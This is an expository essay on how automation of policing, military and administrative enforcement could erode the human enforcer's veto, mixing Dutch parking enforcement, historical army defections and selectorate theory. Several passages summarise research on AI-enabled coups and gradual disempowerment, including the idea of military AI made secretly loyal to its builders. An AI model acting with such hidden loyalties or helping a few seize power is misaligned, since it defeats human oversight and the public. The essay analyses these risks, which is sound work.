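# The Timing of Automated Military, Police and Administrative Enforcement

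## What is the human enforcer's veto?

The human enforcer's veto is the power of soldiers, police, officials or staff to stop an order or weaken its effect by refusing it, delaying it, leaking it or deserting. Every ruler and firm that imposes rules has faced this veto, because enforcing rules has required people. A city that charges for parking needs inspectors, a government that bans a demonstration needs police to disperse it, and a dictator needs guards. Machines now do part of this work, and the veto may shrink as their share grows.

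The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the observation behind the term in the eighteenth century. He asked why the many submit so easily to the few when force is always on the side of the governed, and answered that governors have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". That opinion could be a belief that the government benefits the country or that it has a right to rule. Hume thought any government was very secure when the first belief prevailed among those who held the force.

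The political theorist Hannah Arendt applied the same point to totalitarian rulers, who need a secret police and a net of informers. Only robot soldiers, she wrote in a passage that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), could permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), Arendt also quoted a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". Armies still recruit people more than half a century later, which is a reason to distrust predicted dates in this field but does not affect her claim about what robot soldiers would make possible.

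### The enforcement chain

The enforcement chain is the work needed to impose a rule: watching for violations, identifying the violator, deciding the sanction, carrying it out, and maintaining the tools used for all of this. When a step needs a person, that person has a chance to refuse.

A parking fine is an everyday example of the chain. An inspector on foot used to do most of the work alone, but in at least forty Dutch municipalities camera cars now do the watching. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the process in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). The enforcement team sets a route, in some cities with planning software. A driver follows it, using paddles on the steering wheel to switch the cameras on and off and avoid filming oncoming traffic. Software reads each number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking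 rights. One supplier claims a rate of 1,200 cars an hour. If the register shows a permit or a payment, the system deletes the photographs. Otherwise the images go to a human reviewer, who decides whether to impose a fine and does so by clicking a button. The motorist is notified by post and can object, then go to court. Collectors pursue those who do not pay.

Several people could still break this chain. The planner could leave out a street, the driver could leave the cameras off, the reviewer could click no, the clerk could uphold every objection, and the collector could decline to pursue the debt. The engineers who maintain the plate-reading software could stop the whole chain at once.

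In the violent case, a government might order its forces to remove protesters who have occupied the capital's main square for a week.

| Step | Who does the work | How they could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | Camera operators, plain-clothes officers, informers | Report a smaller or calmer crowd than the one they see |
| Identifying | Analysts who match faces to names, local officers who know the organisers | Lose a list, or find no match |
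| Deciding | A minister, a police chief, the commander on the spot | Demand the order in writing, wait for daylight, negotiate |
| Carrying out | Riot police, soldiers, drivers, jailers | Stand still, fire high, open the cordon, go home |
| Keeping the means working | Mechanics, signallers, armourers, fuel clerks | Declare vehicles unfit, let the radios fail, hold back ammunition |

The two chains have the same steps but very different weak points. A parking reviewer who rejects a fine costs the city at most about 79 euros. Using force against a crowd in a square takes hundreds of enforcers together, in sight of each other and of the people their commanders want them to hurt. If they refuse, they can decide the outcome in an afternoon.

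### Ways of refusing

An enforcer can openly refuse a superior's order. This is dangerous because it shows the ruler whom to punish, but it also shows colleagues who object that they are not alone. An officer who shirks appears to obey but arrives late, searches the wrong house or aims badly, and the ruler may take a long time to notice. Leniency differs from shirking in that the rules allow it, as when an officer gives a warning where a fine was also possible. A leak may not stop the order, but it warns the targets or gives evidence to journalists and judges. A deserter withdraws his labour from this order and all later ones, and sometimes takes his weapon with him.

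An employer can abolish some of these forms of veto without any machine. The Department for Transport's *Statutory guidance for local authorities in England on civil enforcement of parking* recommends that discretion rest mainly with the office staff who handle challenges, to protect street officers from allegations of inconsistency, favouritism or bribery. Councils may still let an officer give a verbal warning for a minor contravention. Under the *Parking Service Cancellation Policy* (2022) of Three Rivers District Council, north-west of London, street officers must issue a penalty when they see a vehicle parked in contravention, and they cannot cancel it afterwards. Only office staff can lawfully be lenient. A street officer could still ignore a contravention unlawfully, but a camera that records every plate removes much of that option too.

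The department's reasons also show that the veto can be used well or badly. An officer with latitude can let off a driver who was rushing someone to hospital, but can also let off a friend. Police who might refuse to fire on a crowd might equally refuse to protect a minority from one, and soldiers can overthrow an elected government as well as a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their institutions by small steps, argues that AI officials, if successfully controlled, would neither take part in corruption nor challenge authority out of personal conviction. Preserving officials' ability to act on conviction therefore means tolerating some corruption, unless there is a way to separate the two.

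One person's refusal seldom matters much, since a commander can order someone else to do the job. It matters more when many people refuse separately, or when the person who refuses has a rare skill. When a whole unit refuses, such as a battalion or a police district, the commander also loses its equipment and organisation, and every other unit changes its expectations about what will happen. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, stresses these expectations. It argues that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, provided that they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Units that do nothing can therefore decide the outcome,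 either for a ruler or against one.

The people who matter most are the blocking group, the smallest set whose refusal would halt enforcement and whom the ruler could not replace in time. Both individuals and whole units have refused in the past, with mixed results.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in an automated system by their relation to the "loop", the cycle in which the system observes, decides and acts. In a parking system with a human in the loop, no fine goes out until a reviewer approves it. With a human on the loop, each fine goes out after, say, an hour unless a reviewer cancels it. With humans out of the loop, the software issues the fine and nobody judges the individual case. For an armed drone, the equivalents are an operator who approves each strike, an operator who can only watch and abort, and no operator once the drone is in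 the air. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval after activation, so a drone whose operator can only abort counts as one.

Moving the reviewer from in the loop to on the loop changes the veto greatly because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. A slow, frightened or undecided reviewer holds up a fine when in the loop but lets it through when on the loop. Shirking, the easiest and safest way to weaken an order, therefore stops working, and the reviewer has to cancel the fine deliberately, in time and probably on record.

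A person in the loop may also have no real influence. Nominal review is formal human approval that is too fast, too uninformed or too hard to withhold to change outcomes. Gemeente Rotterdam, the city's government, assures motorists that its scan cars involve no automated decision-making and that a person always helps judge whether a charge is due. The data protection authority also found that a human check always follows when a scan car flags a vehicle. In four of the nine cities that described their procedure for its study, reviewers do the check entirely at a distance, in a closed office. Employers set no time limit, but the authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers judge tens of images a minute. At twenty a minute, each gets three seconds. The reviewer sees still photographs, the plate and often the car's history of fines, but cannot walk round the car or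 see that its owner is unloading a washing machine.

The authority estimates that more than 10% of these fines are wrong, because cities overturn about 10% after an objection and not everyone who is wrongly fined objects. This error rate alone doesn't show that the review is nominal, because some of the errors come from what the photographs leave out, and a careful reviewer with ten minutes would make them too. The authority also lacks the data to say whether scan cars have produced more wrong fines than inspectors on foot. A better test of the review would be how many flagged cars the reviewers let go, and whether that number would rise if they had more time or could send someone to look. Three of the nine cities send an inspector when the reviewer is in doubt, and two always check on the spot. The authority does not name the cities, so its findings don't show how Rotterdam's reviewers work.

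The parking reviewer has to decide quickly and with poor information. How hard it is to refuse matters more in an army, where an officer might need no reasons to approve a target but a written justification to reject it. The officer would then approve by habit, even with plenty of time and excellent pictures.

### Three questions that people confuse

Arguments about automated enforcement often confuse three questions: whether a machine could do a task, whether a machine does it now, and whether the ruler could manage if the people still involved refused to cooperate. The usual error is to conclude from a demonstration of what a machine can do that a ruler no longer needs human enforcers.

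Dutch parking enforcement shows how these questions differ. Software that already finds the cars without a parking right could easily issue the fines as well, with more mistakes. The cities keep a person at that step, so the answer to the second question is no. On the third, if all the remote reviewers went on strike tomorrow, the city could hire others or send inspectors out on foot as it did before, losing some revenue and convenience. It would probably be hurt far more if the company that supplies the scanning system withdrew or its engineers went on strike, although there are probably fewer engineers than reviewers. All nine cities in one part of the authority's survey outsource their information technology, and six of them also outsource the checks, the collection of fines and the handling of objections.

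The number of people left in an enforcement chain is a poor guide to how much a ruler depends on them. If automation cuts a force from a thousand people to fifty, each of the fifty may be able to do more damage by leaving. But fifty people are also easier to watch, to pay well and to choose for their loyalty. A ruler with plenty of willing recruits may survive a mass refusal without any automation.

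### The claim and the main doubt

Kulveit and his co-authors make the third question central. They argue that states have stayed roughly in line with what people want largely because states have needed people. The security apparatus, by which they mean the police, the intelligence services and the military, ties a government to human values in two ways. The government cannot antagonise the apparatus too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, because the apparatus could overthrow the government or let others do so. The apparatus can also refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or through its individual members. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to weaken both ties while making surveillance and armed force more effective. This could happen without anyone intending it, because governments would adopt the systems to keep up with rival states,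 save money and have more predictable staff, and the veto would disappear as a side effect.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with deliberate seizures of power. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," they write, since armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that reliance. A head of state could then stage a coup without human supporters, and could afterwards replace any allies who had helped. Forethought states the argument's demanding premises, which are AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that fully replace soldiers. The three do not expect AI systems to be loyal to one person by default, because there would be pressure to build systems that follow the law. But they fear that leaders would push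 for personal control anyway and get it, most easily in a crisis.

The main doubt is that automation may only shift dependence from soldiers to the technicians and suppliers who keep the machines running. The parking study offers some evidence for this on a very small scale. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that cities hand so much of the process to contractors that they partly lose control over important safeguards, while remaining responsible for them. A general with a fleet of armed drones would need people to repair them, update their software and defend their networks, and those people could refuse too.

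Those who hold the claim can reply that AI may come to do the work of technicians as well as soldiers, and Davidson and his co-authors do expect AI workers to be able to break strikes. They can also reply that, until then, a technician's veto may be weaker than a soldier's. A soldier sees the person he has orders to shoot, but an engineer working from a maintenance ticket may never learn which order the repaired machine carried out. A supplier might also gain more than a veto. The Forethought report warns that the builders of military AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, which is one reason it recommends that armies buy from several providers.

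Whether a walkout by technicians succeeds depends largely on whether the ruler can replace them before the drones stop working. The walkout stops nothing on the first day, because the drones already in the hangar can still fly. If the ruler has six months of spare parts and can train replacements in three, the walkout fails. If the software needs an update every week to keep working against the enemy's jamming, the walkout may succeed.

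## How often has refusal by soldiers, police or officials stopped a ruler?

Between 1946 and 2014, armies abandoned the autocrat in about half of the crises in which he needed them against a large, mostly peaceful uprising, and nearly all the rulers they abandoned were out of office within a year. These figures come from *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018), which identifies forty such crises, called "dictator's endgames". In each, a mostly peaceful movement demanded that the ruler go, the police could no longer contain the crowds, and the ruler turned to the army.

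| What the army did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year | Democratic transition within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used large-scale violence against the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted loyalty, by staying in barracks or siding with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The two rulers who lasted more than a year after a loyalty shift, in Albania and Madagascar, lost power after the opposition won elections in 1992 and 1993. Of the 19 rulers whose soldiers attacked the crowds, 12 also fell within a year. In Poland in 1970, the army and police bloodily suppressed a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, was still forced out by his Politburo colleagues. Communist rule continued. The last column suggests that the army's choice had more to do with what kind of government came next than with whether the ruler fell.

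These proportions apply only to rulers already facing a serious crisis. Croissant and colleagues started with 79 peaceful campaigns and dropped those that had met less than medium-scale repression, because they assumed that a ruler calls in the army only after his police have tried and failed. Some enforcers had therefore already obeyed in all forty crises. Croissant and colleagues also cite a count in which peaceful protest removed only 7% of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012, while coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third.

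### Do defections bring rulers down?

In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and excluded routine individual desertions. Such defections occurred in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Among 94 nonviolent campaigns, they estimated that defection made success 46 times more likely. That estimate is the best-known statistic on this subject and is much larger than anything in the table.

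The figure of 46 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that success becomes 46 times as likely. Suppose that one peaceful campaign in ten succeeds when the troops stay loyal. The odds of success are then 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 46 gives 46 to 9, which is a success rate of about 84%, or roughly eight times the original rate. The estimate is also imprecise, because the model fits nine explanatory variables twice to the same 94 cases. Nearly half of the successful peaceful campaigns won without any large defection in the security forces.

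Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) expanded the article into a book of the same title, whose statistics are now in dispute. In April 2026 they issued an erratum and corrected tables, replacing a set of corrections from 2019. That month Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argued that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that other results change when the model is modestly altered. They question the claim that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones, but don't conclude that nonviolence backfires. The figure of forty-six comes from the earlier article, but that article belongs to the same research programme and uses a similar kind of model, so the figure's size deserves little weight, though its direction matches that of the forty endgames.

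A bigger problem is that soldiers may defect because the ruler is already losing. If the treasury is empty and foreign allies have gone, the regime may fall whatever the army does, and soldiers who see this will stay at home. The data will then show a defection followed by a fall. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design can't establish causation, because it doesn't track the order of events within a campaign. The forty endgames give a rough idea of how much this matters. Rulers fell within a year in 90% of the crises where the army defected or staged a coup, and in 63% of those where it fought for the ruler. The army's choice could explain the 27-point difference, or perhaps only part of it if armies tended to abandon weaker rulers.

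Missing cases also distort the evidence. Stephan and Chenoweth concede that their list can't include peaceful movements that governments crushed early, and *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) discusses how researchers may have overlooked campaigns. In many of the missing campaigns, the enforcers probably obeyed orders.

Stephan and Chenoweth were surprised to find that peaceful campaigns in the 2008 data were not significantly more likely than violent ones to produce defections. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think the measure was too coarse. When they separated the kinds of disloyalty, they found that peaceful campaigns made shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching were more likely in violent campaigns. This makes sense, since soldiers in a civil war may have a rebel army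 to join, while police facing a crowd can disobey by doing nothing.

### Leipzig, Moscow, Tunis, Cairo and Dhaka

Individual cases show more about causation, because one can ask whether the ruler still had the means to win when his enforcers refused.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had assembled some 8,000 police, secret police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's letter promising to defend socialism with weapons if necessary. Some militiamen failed to report for duty. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other local figures, three of them party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief of the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, promised to call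 back. Hackenberg couldn't wait and ordered his forces to pull back and defend only themselves. Krenz called to approve the order after most of the march was over. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, resigned nine days later.

The decisive refusal in Leipzig came from a middle-ranking official who would not order a massacre without backing from his superiors. Nobody mutinied, and the state still had enough armed men that evening to kill many people, so his hesitation mattered. But East Germany's leaders also knew that Soviet troops would not rescue them, and a massacre might only have postponed their fall.

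The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is stronger evidence for the veto. On 18 August a group of Soviet ministers and security chiefs confined the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday residence in Crimea, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, the White House, with a crowd around it. A few tank crews joined him. On the night of 20 August the plotters needed Alpha, the KGB's elite counter-terrorist unit, to lead an assault on the building, but its officers refused. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. The plotters had thousands of other soldiers in the city, but few of them could have taken a defended building quickly, so the refusal of perhaps a few hundred specialists, helped by senior generals who stalled, was enough to stop the coup.

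In Tunisia, President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali sent in the army after police killed protesters in the winter of 2010–11. There is no good evidence that he ordered it to shoot, although the story that General Rachid Ammar refused such an order spread around the world. The army did little beyond protecting buildings, and soldiers climbed out of their vehicles to pose for photographs with demonstrators. On 14 January 2011 the commander of a police anti-terrorist unit, acting without orders, detained members of the president's family at the airport. Ben Ali left for Saudi Arabia the same day.

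Two weeks later crowds in Egypt overwhelmed the police, and the army took over the streets of Cairo. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the people. On 2 February it stood by while supporters of President Hosni Mubarak attacked protesters in Tahrir Square. On 11 February the generals removed Mubarak and took power, which Croissant and colleagues count as a coup. The generals allowed an election and then, in July 2013, overthrew its winner, Mohamed Morsi. The following month security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day at Rabaa Square in Cairo, so the army's refusal in 2011 did not protect later protesters.

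Bangladesh is the most recent success. In July 2024 Sheikh Hasina's government met student protests over job quotas with gunfire, a curfew and the army. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) describes how the students' demand changed from quota reform to the prime minister's resignation. Organisers asked workers abroad to stop sending money home, and called people from outside the capital to a "Long March to Dhaka". By then repression was bringing more people out. The army chief, Waker-uz-Zaman, was related to Hasina by marriage, and she had appointed him six weeks earlier. On the evening of 4 August, according to officers who spoke to Reuters, he and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that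 as many as 1,400 people had died. The army refused after the police and others had obeyed for weeks, and at a point when enforcing the curfew would have meant shooting into a far larger crowd.

### Beijing and Damascus

In May 1989, China's leaders overcame a general's refusal to enforce martial law, which they had decided on after students occupied Tiananmen Square. Superiors told Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to bring his troops into Beijing. He declined to lead them, arguing that the problem was political. The army replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. When unarmed columns tried to enter the city on 20 May, residents surrounded the lorries and talked to the soldiers, and the columns withdrew.

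The leadership then had two weeks to prepare a second attempt. It kept the soldiers outside the city, away from the crowds, fed them official news, and brought in units from several parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the troops returned with live ammunition and tanks and killed at least hundreds of people. Xu's former army fought its way in from the west. According to later Chinese accounts, one divisional commander kept his men out of the city by claiming to have lost radio contact, but Croissant and colleagues found no intact unit that joined the protesters. Xu was brave and held a senior post, but the leadership could replace him. It had time to choose among its troops, perhaps 200,000 of whom took part in the operation.

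In Syria, desertions early in the civil war weakened the army but did not stop the ruler. The Assad family had filled sensitive posts with relatives, fellow Alawites, members of other minorities and men from their home region. When peaceful protests began in 2011, Bashar al-Assad sent reliable elite units against the demonstrators, who came mainly from the Sunni majority. Many Sunni conscripts and officers later deserted, and some formed rebel forces, but most left singly or in small groups and the elite units stayed intact. Assad kept power for thirteen more years with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force. In late 2024, those allies were busy elsewhere, and most of the army would not fight when rebels launched an offensive. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December and fled four days later.

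### Why forces stay or leave

Assad's pay rise came too late to be worth anything, because he could keep paying it only if he survived. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, found a similar weakness in Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, where leaders lost their armies because they could no longer credibly promise money and position or threaten punishment.

In an influential 2004 article on why Middle Eastern autocracies had lasted, the political scientist Eva Bellin argued that the security forces' will to repress depends on whether the state can pay them, whether it has foreign backing, how many people are protesting, and how the forces recruit and promote. An army with its own rules and careers can expect to survive the ruler's fall, while one that promotes by family and sect has more to fear from it. This fits the contrast between Tunisia and Syria.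 Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), added the army's internal cohesion and the generals' opinion of the regime's legitimacy.

Croissant and colleagues tested several such explanations on their forty cases, and some did poorly. One was that soldiers are less willing to shoot protesters who resemble them, but in 15 of the 19 crackdowns the crowd was diverse and fairly similar to the army. An army's human rights record was somewhat more informative, perhaps because officers who have tortured people have reason to fear the next government. Of the 25 armies with bad records, 14 tried to repress the protests, compared with 5 of the 15 with better records.

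What soldiers expect other soldiers to do may matter as much as any of this. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups, Naunihal Singh concluded that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they dread fighting other soldiers. Plotters therefore seize the radio station early to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Similarly, a colonel ordered to clear a square of protesters gains little by refusing if he expects the other regiments to obey, and takes a great risk by obeying if he expects them to refuse. Formal models of loyalty start from such self-fulfilling expectations.

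It also makes the selection problem harder to solve, because soldiers who leave in expectation of the ruler's fall also help cause it. Moscow's plotters would probably have stayed in power, at least for a while, if their soldiers had stayed with them. It is much less certain that Hasina would have.

### How rulers prevent refusal without machines

Rulers have long weakened the veto, for example by recruiting people who have little in common with those they will police. Bahrain's Sunni royal family recruits Sunnis from abroad into its forces to control a mostly Shia population, and those forces suppressed the protests of 2011. South Korea had no ethnic divide to exploit, but in 1980 Chun Doo-hwan sent troops from his home region, Kyongsang, against an uprising in Kwangju, a city in the rival region of Cholla. Hundreds died. Bivens and Thurber (2026), in *Resistance is Not Futile*, find that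 campaigns made up only of politically excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged groups, as one would expect if soldiers were more willing to attack outsiders.

Another method is to reserve the senior ranks for loyalists. In the forty endgames, armies whose officers were selected for loyalty repressed the protests in 11 of 17 cases, while other armies did so in 8 of 23.

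Armies have less often defended rulers who kept parallel forces, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They defended 12 of the 28 rulers (43%) who had a security agency to watch or balance the army, compared with 7 of the 12 (58%) who had no such agency. Neu (2018) suggests this is because splitting an army into rival factions damages its ability to function and leaves its officers resentful when a crisis comes. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, likewise found defection more likely where rulers had used a broad set of measures against coups. However, frightened rulers adopt more of these measures, so this link may partly reflect armies that were already disloyal. The purpose of the division also seems to matter. A study summarised in the Peace Science Digest found that forces divided for specialisation, as when riot police and soldiers have separate jobs, were less likely to defect.

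Rotating commanders stops them from building a following of their own. Mao Zedong exchanged the posts of eight of China's eleven regional military commanders in December 1973, and each moved without his staff. But a newly arrived commander doesn't know his officers or the area.

### How readily individuals refuse

All these methods work on groups. They would hardly be necessary if people were naturally reluctant to harm strangers on command, but the evidence suggests that many people are not. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter in a lab coat asked them to give another man a stronger electric shock for every wrong answer. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

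Milgram's variations are more useful than the headline figure. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers obeyed to the end. Seeing others refuse made refusal much easier, and only 4 of 40 obeyed to the end after two people posing as volunteers refused in front of them. Dividing the work made refusal rarer, and 37 of 40 carried on when they only read out the questions and someone else pressed the switch. Enforcement divides the work in much the same way, between the person who finds the target and the person who acts.

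Later research has weakened Milgram's findings without overturning them. Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 28 of 40 volunteers were ready to go further. But Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from the script to press reluctant volunteers. She also found that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the scientific purpose, and note that the bluntest order, that volunteers had no choice, worked badly. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt someone.

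*Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, which consisted mostly of middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and elderly. He was visibly distressed and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward. Others slipped away or asked for relief once the shooting had started, and Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided killing. The rest shot about 1,500 people.

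Trapp's men risked little by refusing. Browning found no recorded case in which the German authorities severely punished a man for declining to shoot unarmed civilians. He attributes the majority's compliance mainly to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, using many of the same interrogations, blamed a murderous antisemitism that the men already shared. The minority who refused did not save the village's Jews. The commanders also adapted in later operations by handing much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and using the policemen to clear ghettos and load trains.

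### Officials who would not work

Civil servants rarely face a crowd, and their refusals are less visible. In March 1920 a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as chancellor of Germany. The head of the army office, Hans von Seeckt, would not send troops to fire on other troops, and the elected government fled. Senior officials in the ministries refused to follow Kapp's instructions, and the central bank would not release money on his signature. The trade unions and the Social Democrats also called a general strike that shut down transport and power. Kapp gave up four days after taking power.

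The strike probably did more than the officials, but the two happened at once, so their effects can't be measured separately. The bank's refusal did hurt Kapp directly, since he had soldiers to pay. Hitler's government, which came to office legally in 1933, met no comparable refusal. Within ten weeks it had a law allowing it to dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents, and most of the officials who were not dismissed went on working.

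## How many loyal people does a ruler need once coercion is automated?

Wolfgang Kapp had enough soldiers to take Berlin in 1920 but too few supporters to govern. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on authoritarian government, that "no dictator rules alone". Whether a ruler will need fewer supporters if machines take over the work of soldiers and police depends on why rulers need supporters and what it costs to keep them.

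### Selectorate theory

The best-known attempt to count the supporters a ruler needs is selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2005) set out in *The Logic of Political Survival*, first published in 2003. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could join his winning coalition. The winning coalition, W, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support he must keep. People outside the selectorate are disenfranchised.

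In a direct presidential election with two candidates, S is the electorate and W is about half of it. In a two-party parliament elected by constituency, W can be as small as a quarter of the voters, because the prime minister needs half the seats and winning each seat takes half its voters. A one-party state may have millions of party members in S and a few hundred or a few thousand officials and generals in W. In a military junta, both groups are small.

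The size of W affects what the leader spends money on. If he has 100 million to spend on his supporters, he can keep 100 generals happy with private rewards worth a million each, such as cash, villas and import licences. Five million voters would get only 20 each, so they would probably prefer a road or a vaccination programme. These public goods also benefit people who don't support the leader, so the disenfranchised gain too when the coalition is large.

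King Leopold II, who ruled two countries at once, is a standard illustration. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament, and his reign brought a wider franchise and limits on child labour. In the Congo Free State, which he held as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, he needed little more than the officers of a private army, who enforced rubber quotas with hostage-taking, mutilation and murder. The two cases share a ruler but differ in many other ways, including that the Congolese were a distant colonised people whom few Belgians regarded as equals.

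Supporters are more loyal when W/S, the share of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, is small. A supporter who deserts to a challenger may be promised a place in the new coalition but dropped once the challenger is in power. If a leader needs 100 people out of a selectorate of 10,000, a deserter has perhaps one chance in a hundred of a lasting place under the next leader, so he will stay for modest pay. If a junta leader needs 10 of 20 colonels, a deserter has an even chance, so the leader must pay more to keep him.

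### What supporters cost

A simplified version of the model gives a numerical example. It leaves out the full theory's public goods, taxation and personal ties between leaders and followers. Each year the leader has a budget R and pays each member of his coalition z. Members value a payment next year at a fraction d of the same payment today, so a place in the coalition that pays z every year is worth z/(1 − d), or ten years' pay if d = 0.9.

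A challenger can outbid the leader at first by sharing out the whole budget in his first year, which gives each of his W supporters R/W. After that he behaves like any other leader. He pays z and chooses his coalition afresh from the selectorate, so the deserter has a chance of W/S of being in it. A member therefore stays if

z/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + d(W/S) × z/(1 − d)

The leader pays the smallest z that satisfies this condition. Multiplying it by W gives his total bill, (1 − d)R/(1 − dW/S), and the share of the budget that he keeps is

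d(1 − W/S)/(1 − dW/S)

The table applies these formulas to a selectorate of 10,000 people, a budget of 100 million and d = 0.9.

| Size of coalition | W/S | Leader's bill | Pay per member | Share the leader keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 52.6 million | 5,800 | 47.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 18.2 million | 3,600 | 81.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.0 million | 11,000 | 89.0% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10.1 million | 101,000 | 89.9% |

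Cutting the coalition from 5,000 to 1,000 reduces the bill by two-fifths. Cutting it again from 1,000 to 100 saves only another 8%, because the challenger can still offer the whole budget and now has fewer people to divide it among. The bill never falls below 10% of the budget (1 − d). A dictator who already depends on a few hundred people would therefore save little by doing without most of them, while a leader with a broad coalition has much more to gain.

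The leader saves nothing if the selectorate shrinks in proportion to the coalition. For example, automation might cut an officer corps from 10,000 to 1,000, and the number of officers whose support he needs from 1,000 to 100. W/S is still 0.1 and he still pays 11 million, but each remaining officer gets ten times as much.

Pay per member also suggests who would support such a change. In a small coalition, members who keep their places gain when others lose theirs, so they might help the leader automate their colleagues' jobs. Members of a coalition of 9,000 would lose money if it shrank to 5,000, so they have reason to resist. The turning point in this version is a W/S of about 0.56. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a similar pattern in the full theory, where members of a small coalition want it to shrink and members of a large one want it to grow.

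Automation could also reduce what a leader pays his officials before it replaces any of them, as soon as they believe that it could. In the model, S matters because it is the pool of possible replacements, and software that could credibly do an official's job has the same effect as a larger pool. If a leader needs 1,000 officials out of 2,000 qualified people, he pays them 18% of the budget. If software made them as easy to replace as if there were 100,000 qualified people, he would pay them 10%.

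All these figures assume that supporters expect the regime to last. If their doubts lower d to 0.5, the leader has to hand over about half the budget even when W/S is 0.01. Bashar al-Assad's pay rise four days before he fled Syria is an extreme example. If he had replaced his soldiers with machines, he would have had the same problem with the people he still needed.

### How well the theory fits the data

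Critics dispute the statistical support for selectorate theory. In the book, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors related coalition size to public spending, literacy, life expectancy and other outcomes across many countries. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so a test has to separate the effect of coalition size from democracy's other effects. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book's procedure attributed every effect that coalition size shared with democracy to coalition size alone. When they controlled for democracy directly, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The book had estimated that life expectancy was 13.5 years higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest, and Clarke and Stone found this effect more than four times too high.

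In their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the procedure but disputed that coalition size fails to predict public goods and private rewards. They offered new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy.

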